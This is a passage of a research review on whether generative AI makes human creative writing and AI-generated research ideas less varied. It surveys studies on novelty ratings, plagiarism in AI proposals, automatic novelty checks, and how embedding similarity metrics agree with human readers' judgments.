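The explanation also depends on AI increasing word variety, which it doesn't always do. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews a study in which writing with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, made both words and content less diverse. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) found somewhat richer vocabulary among students with unlimited AI access than among those with none (9.56 against 8.96 on a measure of distinct words adjusted for length). It found no significant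 difference in graded quality, but the trial was too small to detect any but very large effects on grades.

Miletić and Falk's result is the more serious difficulty for the account of admissions essays. Their readers preferred the AI-edited passages, which had lower lexical diversity, so varied wording can't explain the preference. The result doesn't refute the account, because the readers rated clarity and excitement, not originality, but it shows that readers can prefer AI-edited text for other reasons.

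### How large the effect is across studies

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 experiments and before-and-after comparisons in a meta-analysis, a statistical method for pooling separate studies. All of them compared people working with generative AI to people working without it. They found a small but significant rise in similarity, and their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts it at d = 0.334 across 61 separate measurements.

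The average AI-assisted result was about a third of a standard deviation closer to the others than the average unaided one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 63% of AI-assisted results would be more typical than the average unaided result, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. Doshi and Hauser found an increase in similarity of about half a standard deviation, a little above the pooled figure. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that selective publication explained the result.

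The effect was stronger when people had to generate ideas for a specific problem, such as improving public transport, than in open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip (examples from Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the narrowing continued on later tasks done without AI, but this rests on few studies.

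Dolan reports that many of the studies measured similarity by comparing embeddings or similar representations, while others had experts rate the variety of meanings. The pooled effect therefore mostly reflects automated measurements, and few of the 19 studies can show whether ordinary readers would notice it.

A meta-analysis also supports the other half of the pattern, higher ratings. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* pooled 44 studies and found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone on creative tasks by 0.54 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.81). It noted possible publication bias, so the true figure may be lower. For AI working alone, *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?* pooled 17 studies and found only a small, non-significant overall advantage over humans, and that a few studies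 with very large effects accounted for AI's apparent lead in originality.

### When AI help did not reduce variety

Doshi and Hauser found that stories by writers with AI access were about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas than unaided stories. If writers anchor on the ideas they receive, their work should stay varied when those ideas are varied or come from people. Several experiments support this.

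*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the eight-sentence story experiment with ideas generated from a range of AI personas. Stories written with one AI idea scored 0.49 points lower on similarity than unaided stories, whereas Doshi and Hauser had found an increase of 0.87. The decrease is not statistically significant on its own, and the experiment had 97 stories, a third as many as the original. But the two estimates are about 2.5 standard errors apart, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

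*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) collected essays from 247 people and used a small GPT model to summarize each in three to five key points. Help from one model made these points more alike than in unaided essays, but with help from two models at once they were as diverse as without help.

Variety also depends on which part of the work AI does. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors, and the set became less varied when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people supplied the ideas and AI polished the wording. Li and colleagues reached a compatible result by putting one person into an otherwise automated chain. A human planner increased the diversity of the finished stories without lowering their creativity ratings, and the gain lasted through every later AI stage. Human revisers also increased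 diversity, but their stories received lower ratings.

When Abdulhai and colleagues asked models only to correct the grammar of student essays, the models still changed the essays' meaning significantly. A metaphor is perhaps short enough for the writer's idea to survive polishing, but an essay gives the model many more chances to change what the writer meant.

Two experiments found that AI increased variety. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, some mixed with AI ideas. Seeing AI ideas made the participants' own ideas more diverse but did not change their average creativity. In Doshi and Hauser's eight-sentence stories, by contrast, originality ratings rose and variety fell. The participants who listed uses only saw the AI ideas in passing,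 while Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for an idea and built a story on it.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) tracked stories over many rounds in networks of people, AI models, or both. The mixed networks started about as diverse as the all-human networks and ended the most diverse. Their creativity ratings also rose, while those of the all-human networks didn't. The all-AI networks started the most diverse but became less so. These results conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that human chains were far more varied than AI chains, though the human chains in that study also lost diversity with each revision. People who build on one another's stories may also converge, and an AI model that writes differently can then introduce material they would not have used.

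These exceptions make it hard to conclude that AI help generally raises ratings while lowering variety. The two effects occur together most reliably when many people take their ideas from the same model.

### Whether the later texts are simply better

AI-assisted texts may get higher ratings because they are better, which is very likely part of the explanation in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Evaluators found the stories written with up to five AI ideas better written, more enjoyable and less boring. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a quick creativity test, which asked them to list ten words as different from one another as possible. Their stories gained up to 10.7% in novelty and 26.6% in how well written they seemed. Writers with high scores gained almost nothing, because their unaided stories already did well.

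Li and colleagues' human writers were also easy to beat. They were paid online workers who had 15 to 20 minutes per stage and often had to continue a stranger's plan. Longer stories tended to score higher, but the AI stories still had higher ratings after Li and colleagues adjusted for length. The AI advantage probably depends on who the human writers are, since the meta-analysis that found a gain of 0.54 also found larger gains for non-experts than for experts.

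Individually better texts can still be less varied as a set, as with the stories about the dead grandmother's letter. Readers are therefore wrong only if they credit a text with originality it lacks. Moon and colleagues claim that raters of the admissions essays made this mistake, but that depends on what "creative" means. If raters took the word to include fresh language, they had good reason to rate the later essays higher, and their ratings don't show that they misjudged the ideas.

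Readers can judge quality and originality differently when they compare several versions side by side. Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, had 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing read the openings of 25 Japanese stories, each followed by four possible endings. One was the author's original, one was written by GPT-4 from the opening alone, one by GPT-4 with detailed instructions, and one by GPT-4 and then edited by the author. Readers ranked the edited AI endings highest for quality and lowest for originality. Most of the differences in quality were small, and the only one the abstract reports as significant was between the edited endings and those GPT-4 wrote from the opening alone.

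Asano and Bastos's readers knew more about fiction than the general public does, and they could compare each ending with three alternatives. Doshi and Hauser's evaluators had neither advantage, and their ratings of novelty and quality rose together. A single text may not give readers enough information to judge novelty separately from quality.

Outside experiments, AI-assisted essays are not always rated higher. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* estimated how much applicants had used AI in their admissions essays and found that greater use was associated with an admissions penalty, which differed between socioeconomic groups. The association remained after adjusting for academic credentials and measurable features of style. Applicants who relied on AI may have had weaker applications in ways these adjustments missed. But admissions officers read hundreds of essays, and some may have learned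 to recognize the style of AI assistants.

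## Expert novelty ratings and duplication in AI research ideas

The evidence so far suggests that researchers' knowledge of their field helps them find copying when they have a reason to search for it, but doesn't show them how much AI ideas repeat one another. Researchers should be better placed than most readers to notice this repetition, because they know the literature and routinely judge whether ideas are new when they review papers.

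### Higher novelty ratings for AI ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large test in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited 104 natural language processing researchers, 49 of whom each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models on one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving code. For each human proposal, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, supplied one on the same topic. A third set contained 49 AI proposals that Si picked by hand instead of relying on the system's own ranking.

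Seventy-nine of the researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. A language model had first rewritten every proposal in the same style, and in a small check, experts who tried to tell AI proposals from human ones were right 50% of the time. Differences between AI and human writing style are therefore unlikely to have influenced the ratings much.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the average novelty score was 4.86 for the human proposals, 5.62 for the AI proposals and 5.78 for the hand-picked ones. According to the review form, a 5 meant that an idea differed from existing ones but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably did. The gap between human and AI proposals was a little over half a standard deviation, and it remained significant when Si and colleagues compared only the scores that the same reviewer had given to both kinds. Feasibility ratings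 did not differ significantly.

Individual reviewers often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, agreement between the halves on the best and worst ideas was 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% for submissions to a major AI conference. The study's comparison was also somewhat unequal, because it set a selection from a large pool of AI ideas against fairly ordinary ideas from people. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, that the AI system sampled and retrieved extensively, while each person contributed one idea. Most of the human writers (37 of 49) thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

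### Two hundred distinct ideas out of 4,000

That pool was much less varied than its size suggests. For each topic, the system generated 4,000 short ideas, with instructions to avoid repeating the titles it had already produced. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, were not duplicates.

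Gupta and Pruthi, whose study comes next, later ran the same system with 500 ideas per topic and got 138 distinct ones. Their topics were different, so the comparison is rough, but it implies that the last 3,500 ideas added only about 60 distinct ones.

The threshold of 0.8 misses some near-copies. Si and colleagues print two ideas called "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting." Both tell a model to hold several answers at once, in imitation of quantum mechanics, and to derive its confidence from the spread. Their similarity is 0.77, so the method treats them as distinct. The method can also mark distinct ideas as duplicates, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that many pairs of answers expressing different ideas exceed 0.8. The study also had no human comparison, and four thousand human ideas about one narrow kind of prompting would surely contain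 many duplicates too. The 5% shows how quickly one model ran out of new ideas, but not how much sooner than people would have.

Both results can hold because reviewers compared each idea with existing work, while the duplication result comes from comparing the ideas with one another. Si and colleagues defined novelty on the review form as being different from "existing works on the topic" and encouraged reviewers to search for related papers. Of the 298 reviews, 80 linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new. Nobody told reviewers to compare the proposals with one another, and they had little opportunity to do so. They judged 3.8 proposals on average, only about 2.3 of them by AI, based on the review counts. The system had also discarded duplicates before choosing which ideas to show.

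A reviewer who received one of the two quantum proposals could reasonably have called it unusual, since few published papers resemble it. Expertise would not have helped the reviewer notice the duplication, because experts know the published literature and the other quantum proposal was not in it. The ratings of stories and essays followed the same pattern, though those readers knew less about their subject.

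### Experts who were looking for plagiarism

Experts can detect a different kind of repetition, copying from published work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to presume that AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to search for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' system, the four AI proposals that group had published as examples, and ten papers by the AI Scientist, which automates research from idea to finished paper.

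The experts scored each document's similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the proposed method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant a large part of it combined two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to check. These authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases where the authors could not be reached.

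One of the confirmed cases, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification," was among the four published examples. In 2024, blind reviewers had given it an average overall score of 6, just above the threshold for acceptance at a major conference, and had given the human proposal printed alongside it 5.5. Gupta and Pruthi's expert matched each part of the "Semantic Resonance" method to a 2023 paper on measuring uncertainty in language models, and that paper's authors agreed. The proposal used new names for the same steps, such as "resonance graph" for what the paper called a weighted adjacency matrix.

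The instruction probably made the difference. The 2024 reviewers judged how new an idea seemed and spent about half an hour on each review. A renamed method can seem new unless the reviewer remembers the original. Someone who assumes that there is a source will look past the names and compare the steps.

The same instruction also seems to have made experts too suspicious. The reported counts imply that they first gave 24 documents a 4 or 5. Source authors responded about 18 of these and lowered six to a 3 or less. If they had also responded about the other six documents and lowered scores at the same rate, the final figure would be about 32%. The source authors may not be neutral either, since they were assessing possible copies of their own work.

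A more serious gap is that nobody searched human proposals for copying in the same way. People also borrow ideas. The 2024 reviewers described the human ideas as more grounded in existing research, and Si and colleagues excluded one of the 50 human submissions because it essentially paraphrased a published abstract. Without a human baseline, the 24% shows that blind reviewers can miss copying in AI proposals, but not that AI proposals contain more copying than human ones.

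Gupta and Pruthi also compared the titles of AI proposals with those of published papers on the same topics. In embedding space, the AI titles were spread only 0.76 times as widely as the human ones, even after the system had removed duplicates. A simple classifier that counted words told AI titles from human titles 94.2% of the time. In a small check by Si and colleagues, experts distinguished AI from human proposals no better than chance, but those proposals had been rewritten in one style, while the classifier could use any difference in wording between the titles.

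### A later test with newer systems

Newer systems may copy less. Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) took up Gupta and Pruthi's concern in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, testing five multi-step methods of generating ideas. Six experts from several disciplines rated one proposal from each method from 0 to 5. Gemini 3 Pro and a method modeled on Google's Co-Scientist, in which several AI agents debate an idea, tied for the highest average novelty rating, 4.17. A method in which the model only criticized and revised its own drafts averaged 2.17.

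Saraogi and colleagues take the high scores as evidence that better methods reduce plagiarism. But their experts rated novelty in the ordinary way, as the reviewers did in 2024 when they passed the renamed uncertainty method. Saraogi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the search for sources. Each method's score also depends on a single proposal. The test shows that experts find some newer AI proposals very original, as they did some older ones, but not whether the newer ones are copied.

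### The spread of 219,655 ideas

The most extensive measurement of variety in AI research ideas involved no human readers. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) paired five idea-generating methods with five language models and collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Each run started with five related papers and an instruction to propose something new. All but the simplest method could also search for more papers.

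The average embedding distance between ideas in the same research area was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers. The AI ideas were closer together for every model and method, and in 11 of the 12 scientific fields, all but mathematics. GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the study, produced the most closely clustered ideas, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the corresponding papers. Mixing models added only a little diversity, since ideas from different models were on average 0.570 apart.

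A gap of 0.045 is consistent but small, and nobody has tested whether a specialist who read fifty ideas of each kind would notice it. Some of the gap may also come from format, since the AI ideas all followed a structured template, which can make texts more alike whatever they propose.

Tang and Yang also had a language model compare each idea with its five starting papers. About 90.4% of the ideas proposed a method that was not in those papers, but only 10.5% posed a new research question. This may help explain the experts' ratings, because reviewers who look mainly for new methods will find something to credit in almost every AI idea. Si and colleagues' reviewers had good reason to look for new methods, since their topics all asked for "novel prompting methods." A collection of AI ideas could contain many new methods and still address the same few questions.

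The AI ideas were also closer to their starting papers (an average distance of 0.322) than were later human papers that cited those papers (0.410). This seems to contradict the 2024 reviewers, who found AI ideas more novel than human ones, but the two studies compared AI ideas with different kinds of human work. Tang and Yang used published papers, while Si and colleagues used proposals that took people an average of 5.5 hours to write.

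### The same suggestion for different researchers

If many researchers ask AI for ideas, different people can receive duplicates that one system would have filtered out. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, looked for this in a small pilot. They gave Claude Haiku, a small model, the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers, eight in each of three areas, and had it suggest one research direction for each researcher. Using the same 0.8 threshold as Si and colleagues, they found two pairs of near-duplicates, so four of the 24 researchers would have received nearly the same direction as someone else. Both pairs concerned uncertainty in the analysis of clinical images, a popular and highly cited theme.

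Two specialists in medical imaging might have chosen that theme without help, and the pilot had no human comparison. Four of 24 is also too few to estimate a rate. But the example shows why a researcher could not notice the overlap alone, since each suggestion fits its recipient and the overlap appears only when the two compare notes or publish.

In a larger set of 95 researchers, the average similarity between any two suggestions was 0.331, but the similarity between a suggestion and its closest neighbor averaged 0.704. Averaging over all pairs hides near-copies, as it does repeated names in fiction. Xu, Wang and colleagues reduced the average closest-neighbor similarity to 0.608 by generating several suggestions for each researcher and choosing among them jointly, with a penalty for similarity to suggestions already given to others. These suggestions fit the researchers almost as well as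 those chosen without the penalty, though a language model judged the fit, not the researchers.

### Novelty ratings after researchers carried out the ideas

Ratings of proposals also poorly predicted how reviewers judged the finished research. In a follow-up to the 2024 study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to each carry out one of the original ideas, 19 of which came from people and 24 from AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running experiments and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers then judged the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows their average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

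| Measure | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished paper | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures and ended up lower. The final differences are not significant when each idea counts once, so the experiment shows that the AI advantage disappeared but gives only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

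The AI ideas' scores fell partly because reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the experiments would succeed, while reviewers of a finished paper could see the results and noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first reviewers had overlooked. This explains the lower scores for excitement and effectiveness, but not for novelty, since an idea doesn't become less new when its experiments fail. Perhaps a finished paper makes an idea's resemblance to existing methods easier to see, because its author has to describe the method concretely and test it against the alternatives. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation. Similar papers might also have appeared between the two reviews, but that should have lowered the novelty scores of the human ideas too, which hardly changed.

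The experiment covers only research on prompting, and its AI-generated ideas all come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer systems have a better record. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions several recent results from AI systems that look like genuine discoveries.

### Automatic novelty checks

Most systems that generate research ideas check novelty automatically rather than with experts, typically by searching for similar papers and having a language model decide whether any is too close. Liu and colleagues tested seven of these checks and one of their own, ClaimNov.

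Liu and colleagues reworded each of 95 recent papers into four proposals that looked new, making 380 copies. A good novelty check should reject a copy when the original paper is in its reference pool and accept it when the original is removed. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate ideas from papers published in 2025 and selected 400 that contained at least one contribution found in later papers but in none of the earlier ones, which a good check should accept.

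| Check | Copies rejected, of 380 | Rejected with the original removed | Ideas researchers later realized, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
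| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The check from the 2024 study caught every copy, but only because it rejected nearly everything. Two others rejected little or nothing. Only CoI-Agent and ClaimNov reliably distinguished copies from new ideas, and the difference in their performance is not clearly significant. ClaimNov splits a proposal into claims and compares each with earlier papers. Its result comes from a test designed by its own developers.

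The 96% is surprising because in 2024 the same filter, combined with a feasibility check, discarded only about 1% of proposals, and the renamed uncertainty method was not among them. Liu and colleagues used a newer model as the judge and gave it a short list of closely related papers, while the original system had to search for them. Gupta and Pruthi's tests suggest that the search matters a great deal. They had GPT-4o write 480 deliberately plagiarized proposals. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, a similar check caught 51.3% of them when it had to find the source and 88.8% when it was given the source. The share of ideas a check rejects therefore depends on the model and the search as well as on the ideas.

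The audit also gives some evidence that AI ideas are not mostly copies. Of 3,000 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated, 407 (about 14%) met the standard for having anticipated later research. A language model judged this by comparing each idea with only the eight closest papers, so it may have missed some earlier work.

Language models may overrate novelty as easily as human reviewers do. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had automated judges compare proposals from several systems and found that GPT-5.5's scored high on novelty but much lower on quality, a pattern they call "novel-but-empty." They also cite an earlier finding that the ideas a language model rates as more novel are less likely to match later research.

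Even a perfect check of this kind would miss the duplication that Si and colleagues measured, because it compares an idea with published papers, as the reviewers in 2024 did. If a hundred laboratories received the same unpublished idea from one model, the check would accept it every time.

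## How far metrics and readers agree on what is similar

Si and colleagues counted two research ideas as duplicates when their embedding similarity was above 0.8. This count measures repetition only if readers would also judge such pairs to be similar. The few studies that have tested this suggest that the most common metric, the embedding similarity of whole texts, partly matches readers' judgments of content but mostly does not match their judgments of layout and style.

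### Separate ratings for meaning and form

Qiu and colleagues ran the most direct recent test. They selected 90 pairs of AI responses to open-ended requests and edited some of them to vary the headers, bullet points and stock opening and closing phrases without changing the content. Three annotators from a pool of eight rated each pair for overall similarity, from 1 to 5. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning (the points and information in the responses) and form (their layout, sentence construction and tone).

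The overall ratings depended mainly on meaning. Their rank correlation with the meaning ratings was 0.714 after adjusting for form, where 1 would mean both ratings put the pairs in the same order. Their correlation with the form ratings was 0.326 after adjusting for meaning.

For three additional pairs, Qiu and colleagues took responses with relatively little content in common and added headers, bullet points, emphasis and stock phrases to both. Annotators rated these pairs lower for meaning than ordinary pairs with similarly low embedding similarity (an average of 2.1 compared with 2.6), but slightly higher for overall similarity (2.4 compared with 2.1). Three pairs are very few, but the ratings suggest that a shared layout can make different answers seem alike.

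Qiu and colleagues then compared the ratings with 25 automatic measures. Whole-text embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with the meaning ratings. A method that compared the responses sentence by sentence reached 0.606 with the same embedding model. It scores each sentence against the most similar sentence in the other response, averages the scores for each response, and combines the two averages. Even BLEU, an old measure that counts shared word sequences, reached 0.538. These results fit their view that a whole-text embedding mainly reflects topic.

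Annotators' form ratings did not correlate significantly with embedding similarity (0.140). They instead followed features visible at a glance, and the best predictors were whether both responses used lists (0.590), how densely they used them (0.548), how long the responses were (0.412), whether they had headers (0.389) and how they were divided into paragraphs (0.388).

Editing some pairs may have lowered the 0.140, since the edits varied the form while keeping the content fixed. But Qiu and colleagues also examined 500 unedited pairs, and embedding similarity was almost unrelated to layout there too. Its correlation was 0.139 with shared use of lists, 0.075 with similarity in length and −0.020 with shared use of headers.

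The advantage of sentence matching over whole-text embedding is less certain, because with only 90 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals for their correlations with meaning ratings overlap (0.46 to 0.72 and 0.22 to 0.59). Annotators also often disagreed about meaning. In the pair that scored 0.852 on embedding similarity, both responses explained what a linear graph is, but their definitions contradicted each other. The three annotators rated the pair 4, 3 and 2 for meaning, and all three gave it a 1 for form.

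This disagreement limits how well any metric could do. Two annotators' meaning ratings correlated at 0.445 on average. If the ratings behave like ordinary noisy measurements, one more annotator's ratings would correlate at about 0.56 with the average of three others. Sentence matching, at 0.606, therefore predicted the group's ratings about as well as another person would have, and embedding similarity did somewhat worse.

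### What the "Artificial Hivemind" claim depends on

The 90 pairs came from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for which Jiang, Chai and colleagues built a collection of responses to study repetition. They gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, chose 100, and had more than 70 models write 50 responses to each. For the 25 models they discuss in detail, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

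Jiang and colleagues considered convergence between models more critical than each model's repetition of itself, because a user who consults several models may gain little variety. Some of their evidence doesn't depend on embeddings. For example, two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page. They also collected 31,250 human annotations, but these cover the quality of responses and which ones people prefer, not whether people found them alike.

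Qiu and colleagues re-examined the convergence between models with 18 models and 279 requests. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between two responses by the same model to the same request (D_intra), between responses by different models to the same request (D_inter), and between responses drawn at random from all models and requests (D_random). They combined these into a normalized similarity:

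$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

N is 1 if two different models' responses are as close as two responses by one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random responses. For embedding similarity, the three distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs, so

$$N = \frac{0.895 - 0.176}{0.895 - 0.101} = \frac{0.719}{0.794} \approx 0.905$$

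This was the highest N of the 25 measures. The same calculation for BLEU gives 0.341, which means the models were much less alike in wording than in their embeddings. The table shows nine of the measures and their correlations with annotators' ratings. The last column gives the change in distance between models from 2024 to 2026, based on 15 open models from five families. A positive number means the models grew less alike.

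| Measure | Correlation with meaning ratings | Correlation with form ratings | N | Change in distance between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.905 | −10.0% |
| Sentence matching | 0.606 | 0.263 | 0.805 | +9.6% |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.538 | 0.325 | 0.341 | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | 0.161 | 0.590 | 0.700 | −39.8% |
| Paragraph density | 0.227 | 0.388 | 0.538 | −22.3% |
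| Response length | 0.217 | 0.412 | 0.433 | +31.5% |
| Vocabulary variety | 0.111 | 0.064 | 0.332 | +78.0% |
| Stock opening phrase | 0.031 | −0.007 | 0.115 | +85.1% |
| Stock closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.101 | +169.0% |

Models converged over these two years when measured by embedding similarity, but moved apart when measured by sentence matching, which agreed best with readers about meaning. If Qiu and colleagues are right that each model increasingly repeats itself while different models do not converge, the Artificial Hivemind claim about repetition within a model holds more strongly than before. The similarity it found between models, which Jiang and colleagues thought more serious, may partly result from the choice of metric.

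### Weak points in the case against convergence

Models diverged most on stock closing phrases, stock openings and vocabulary variety, which correlated only weakly with annotators' ratings (at most 0.111 with either rating). Models converged on three of the five measures that best predicted the form ratings, and the change in a fourth, the use of headers, was not statistically significant. Someone comparing answers from two models would probably find their layout, apart from length, more alike in 2026 than in 2024, and their content slightly less alike. Counting how many metrics rose or fell gives every metric the same weight, whether or not readers notice what it measures.

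The very high N for embedding similarity also depends on the random pairs, which mostly answer different requests. Any metric sensitive to topic puts such pairs far apart, which makes the difference between D_inter and D_intra look small. In raw terms, the embedding distance between models was 74% larger than within a model, but the sentence-matching distance was only 22% larger.

Schaeffer and colleagues applied a stricter baseline to the Hivemind paper, comparing answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. The typical embedding distance between these answers was about 0.3. That figure comes from another embedding model, so it can't simply replace the 0.895, but the baseline matters a lot, since with a D_random of 0.3 the N of 0.905 would fall to about 0.62. Qiu and colleagues accept that N is only useful for ranking measures, and they used raw distances to study change over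 time.

Their models were also mostly small (around 7 to 14 billion parameters), and the sizes within each family varied from year to year. The trends therefore apply to these releases and may not hold for the largest commercial models.

Qiu and colleagues also found that Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which both have public copies from each training stage, clearly converged in content during preference tuning. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Sentence matching and both measures of shared wording also showed convergence, so the choice of metric can't explain this result. However, the two models grew further apart in their use of headers and stock phrases.

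### Eight or nine rivers in ten answers

Readers can also find more sameness than a metric implies. The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* comes from a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted embeddings of 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer comparisons such as a pickpocket or a glacier. These shares overlap because some answers offered several metaphors. In 2,150 answers that Jiang's group had collected from 43 models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving.

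The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but the answers were still very repetitive, and a person who read ten would typically find a river in eight or nine. An average similarity of about 0.8 doesn't show this, because a set with one dominant idea and several rare ones can have the same average as a set of mild rephrasings. It also doesn't show whether people's answers would be more varied. Comparing time to a river is one of the oldest metaphors, and "time" was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

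Embeddings can exaggerate variety as well. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of how widely the answers spread in embedding space rose from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of distinct ideas, based on a language model's labels, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which is not a significant change. The most common idea's share of the answers that the labeling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. Readers would probably notice some improvement, but much less than a near-tripling.

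### The same essays under two embeddings

The choice of embedding model can determine whether AI writing looks homogenized. In *emb-diversity*, which introduces software for measuring diversity, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics, using a general-purpose embedding model trained to capture meaning and another trained to capture writing style.

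| Embedding | Average distance, human essays | Average distance, AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Style | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The AI and human essays were equally varied in meaning, but the AI essays were only about a quarter as far apart in style as the human ones. Whether a researcher reported homogenization would therefore depend on which embedding they used. The two rows are on different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

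The tie in meaning is less informative than it looks, because most pairs of essays were about different topics. The average distance therefore mainly reflects the range of topics, which Su and colleagues had made the same for both sets. Kirk and colleagues likewise found a much smaller loss of diversity across summaries of different posts than across summaries of one post. Comparing only essays on the same topic might reveal a gap in meaning.

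No readers rated these essays, so the experiment can't show which embedding is closer to what people perceive. There are still two reasons to take the style result seriously. Frequent users of AI can recognize its characteristic style, which would be difficult if AI essays varied in style as much as human ones. Qiu and colleagues also tested a different style embedding on their 90 pairs, and its correlation with the form ratings was 0.509, compared with 0.140 for the general-purpose embedding. It predicted the meaning ratings about as well as the general-purpose embedding did (0.415).

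### Sets of answers with known diversity

Researchers can test a diversity metric without relying on opinion by creating texts whose diversity is known in advance. Tevet and Berant (2020) did this before modern chatbots, in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They asked online workers to write five responses to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content. Each worker then chose one of their responses and rephrased it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the original five vary much in content.

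In one example, the prompt asks what someone missed in the first 20 minutes. One set of answers includes "everything," "nothing" and a complaint about the question, while the other has five ways of saying "not much." Other workers, ten for each set, rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5. Tevet and Berant then calculated how often the best possible cutoff on each measure would sort the sets correctly, compared with half the time for guessing.

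| Task | Readers' ratings | Sentence embeddings | Distinct word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings for a short story | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| Replies to a Reddit comment | 81% | 79% | 67% |
| Continuations of a three-word prompt | 89% | 81% | 68% |

Readers did best on every task, and counting distinct word sequences did worst. A person can see that five differently worded answers make the same point, but a metric that counts words will score them as varied. The embeddings came fairly close to the readers, especially on the Reddit replies. Every response in this experiment was short, usually a single sentence. Qiu's sentence matching and D K and Hatzel's comparison of story summaries, which agreed with annotators 82% of the time, also used embeddings of short passages. Embeddings seem to match readers' judgments best when each embedding covers a short text.

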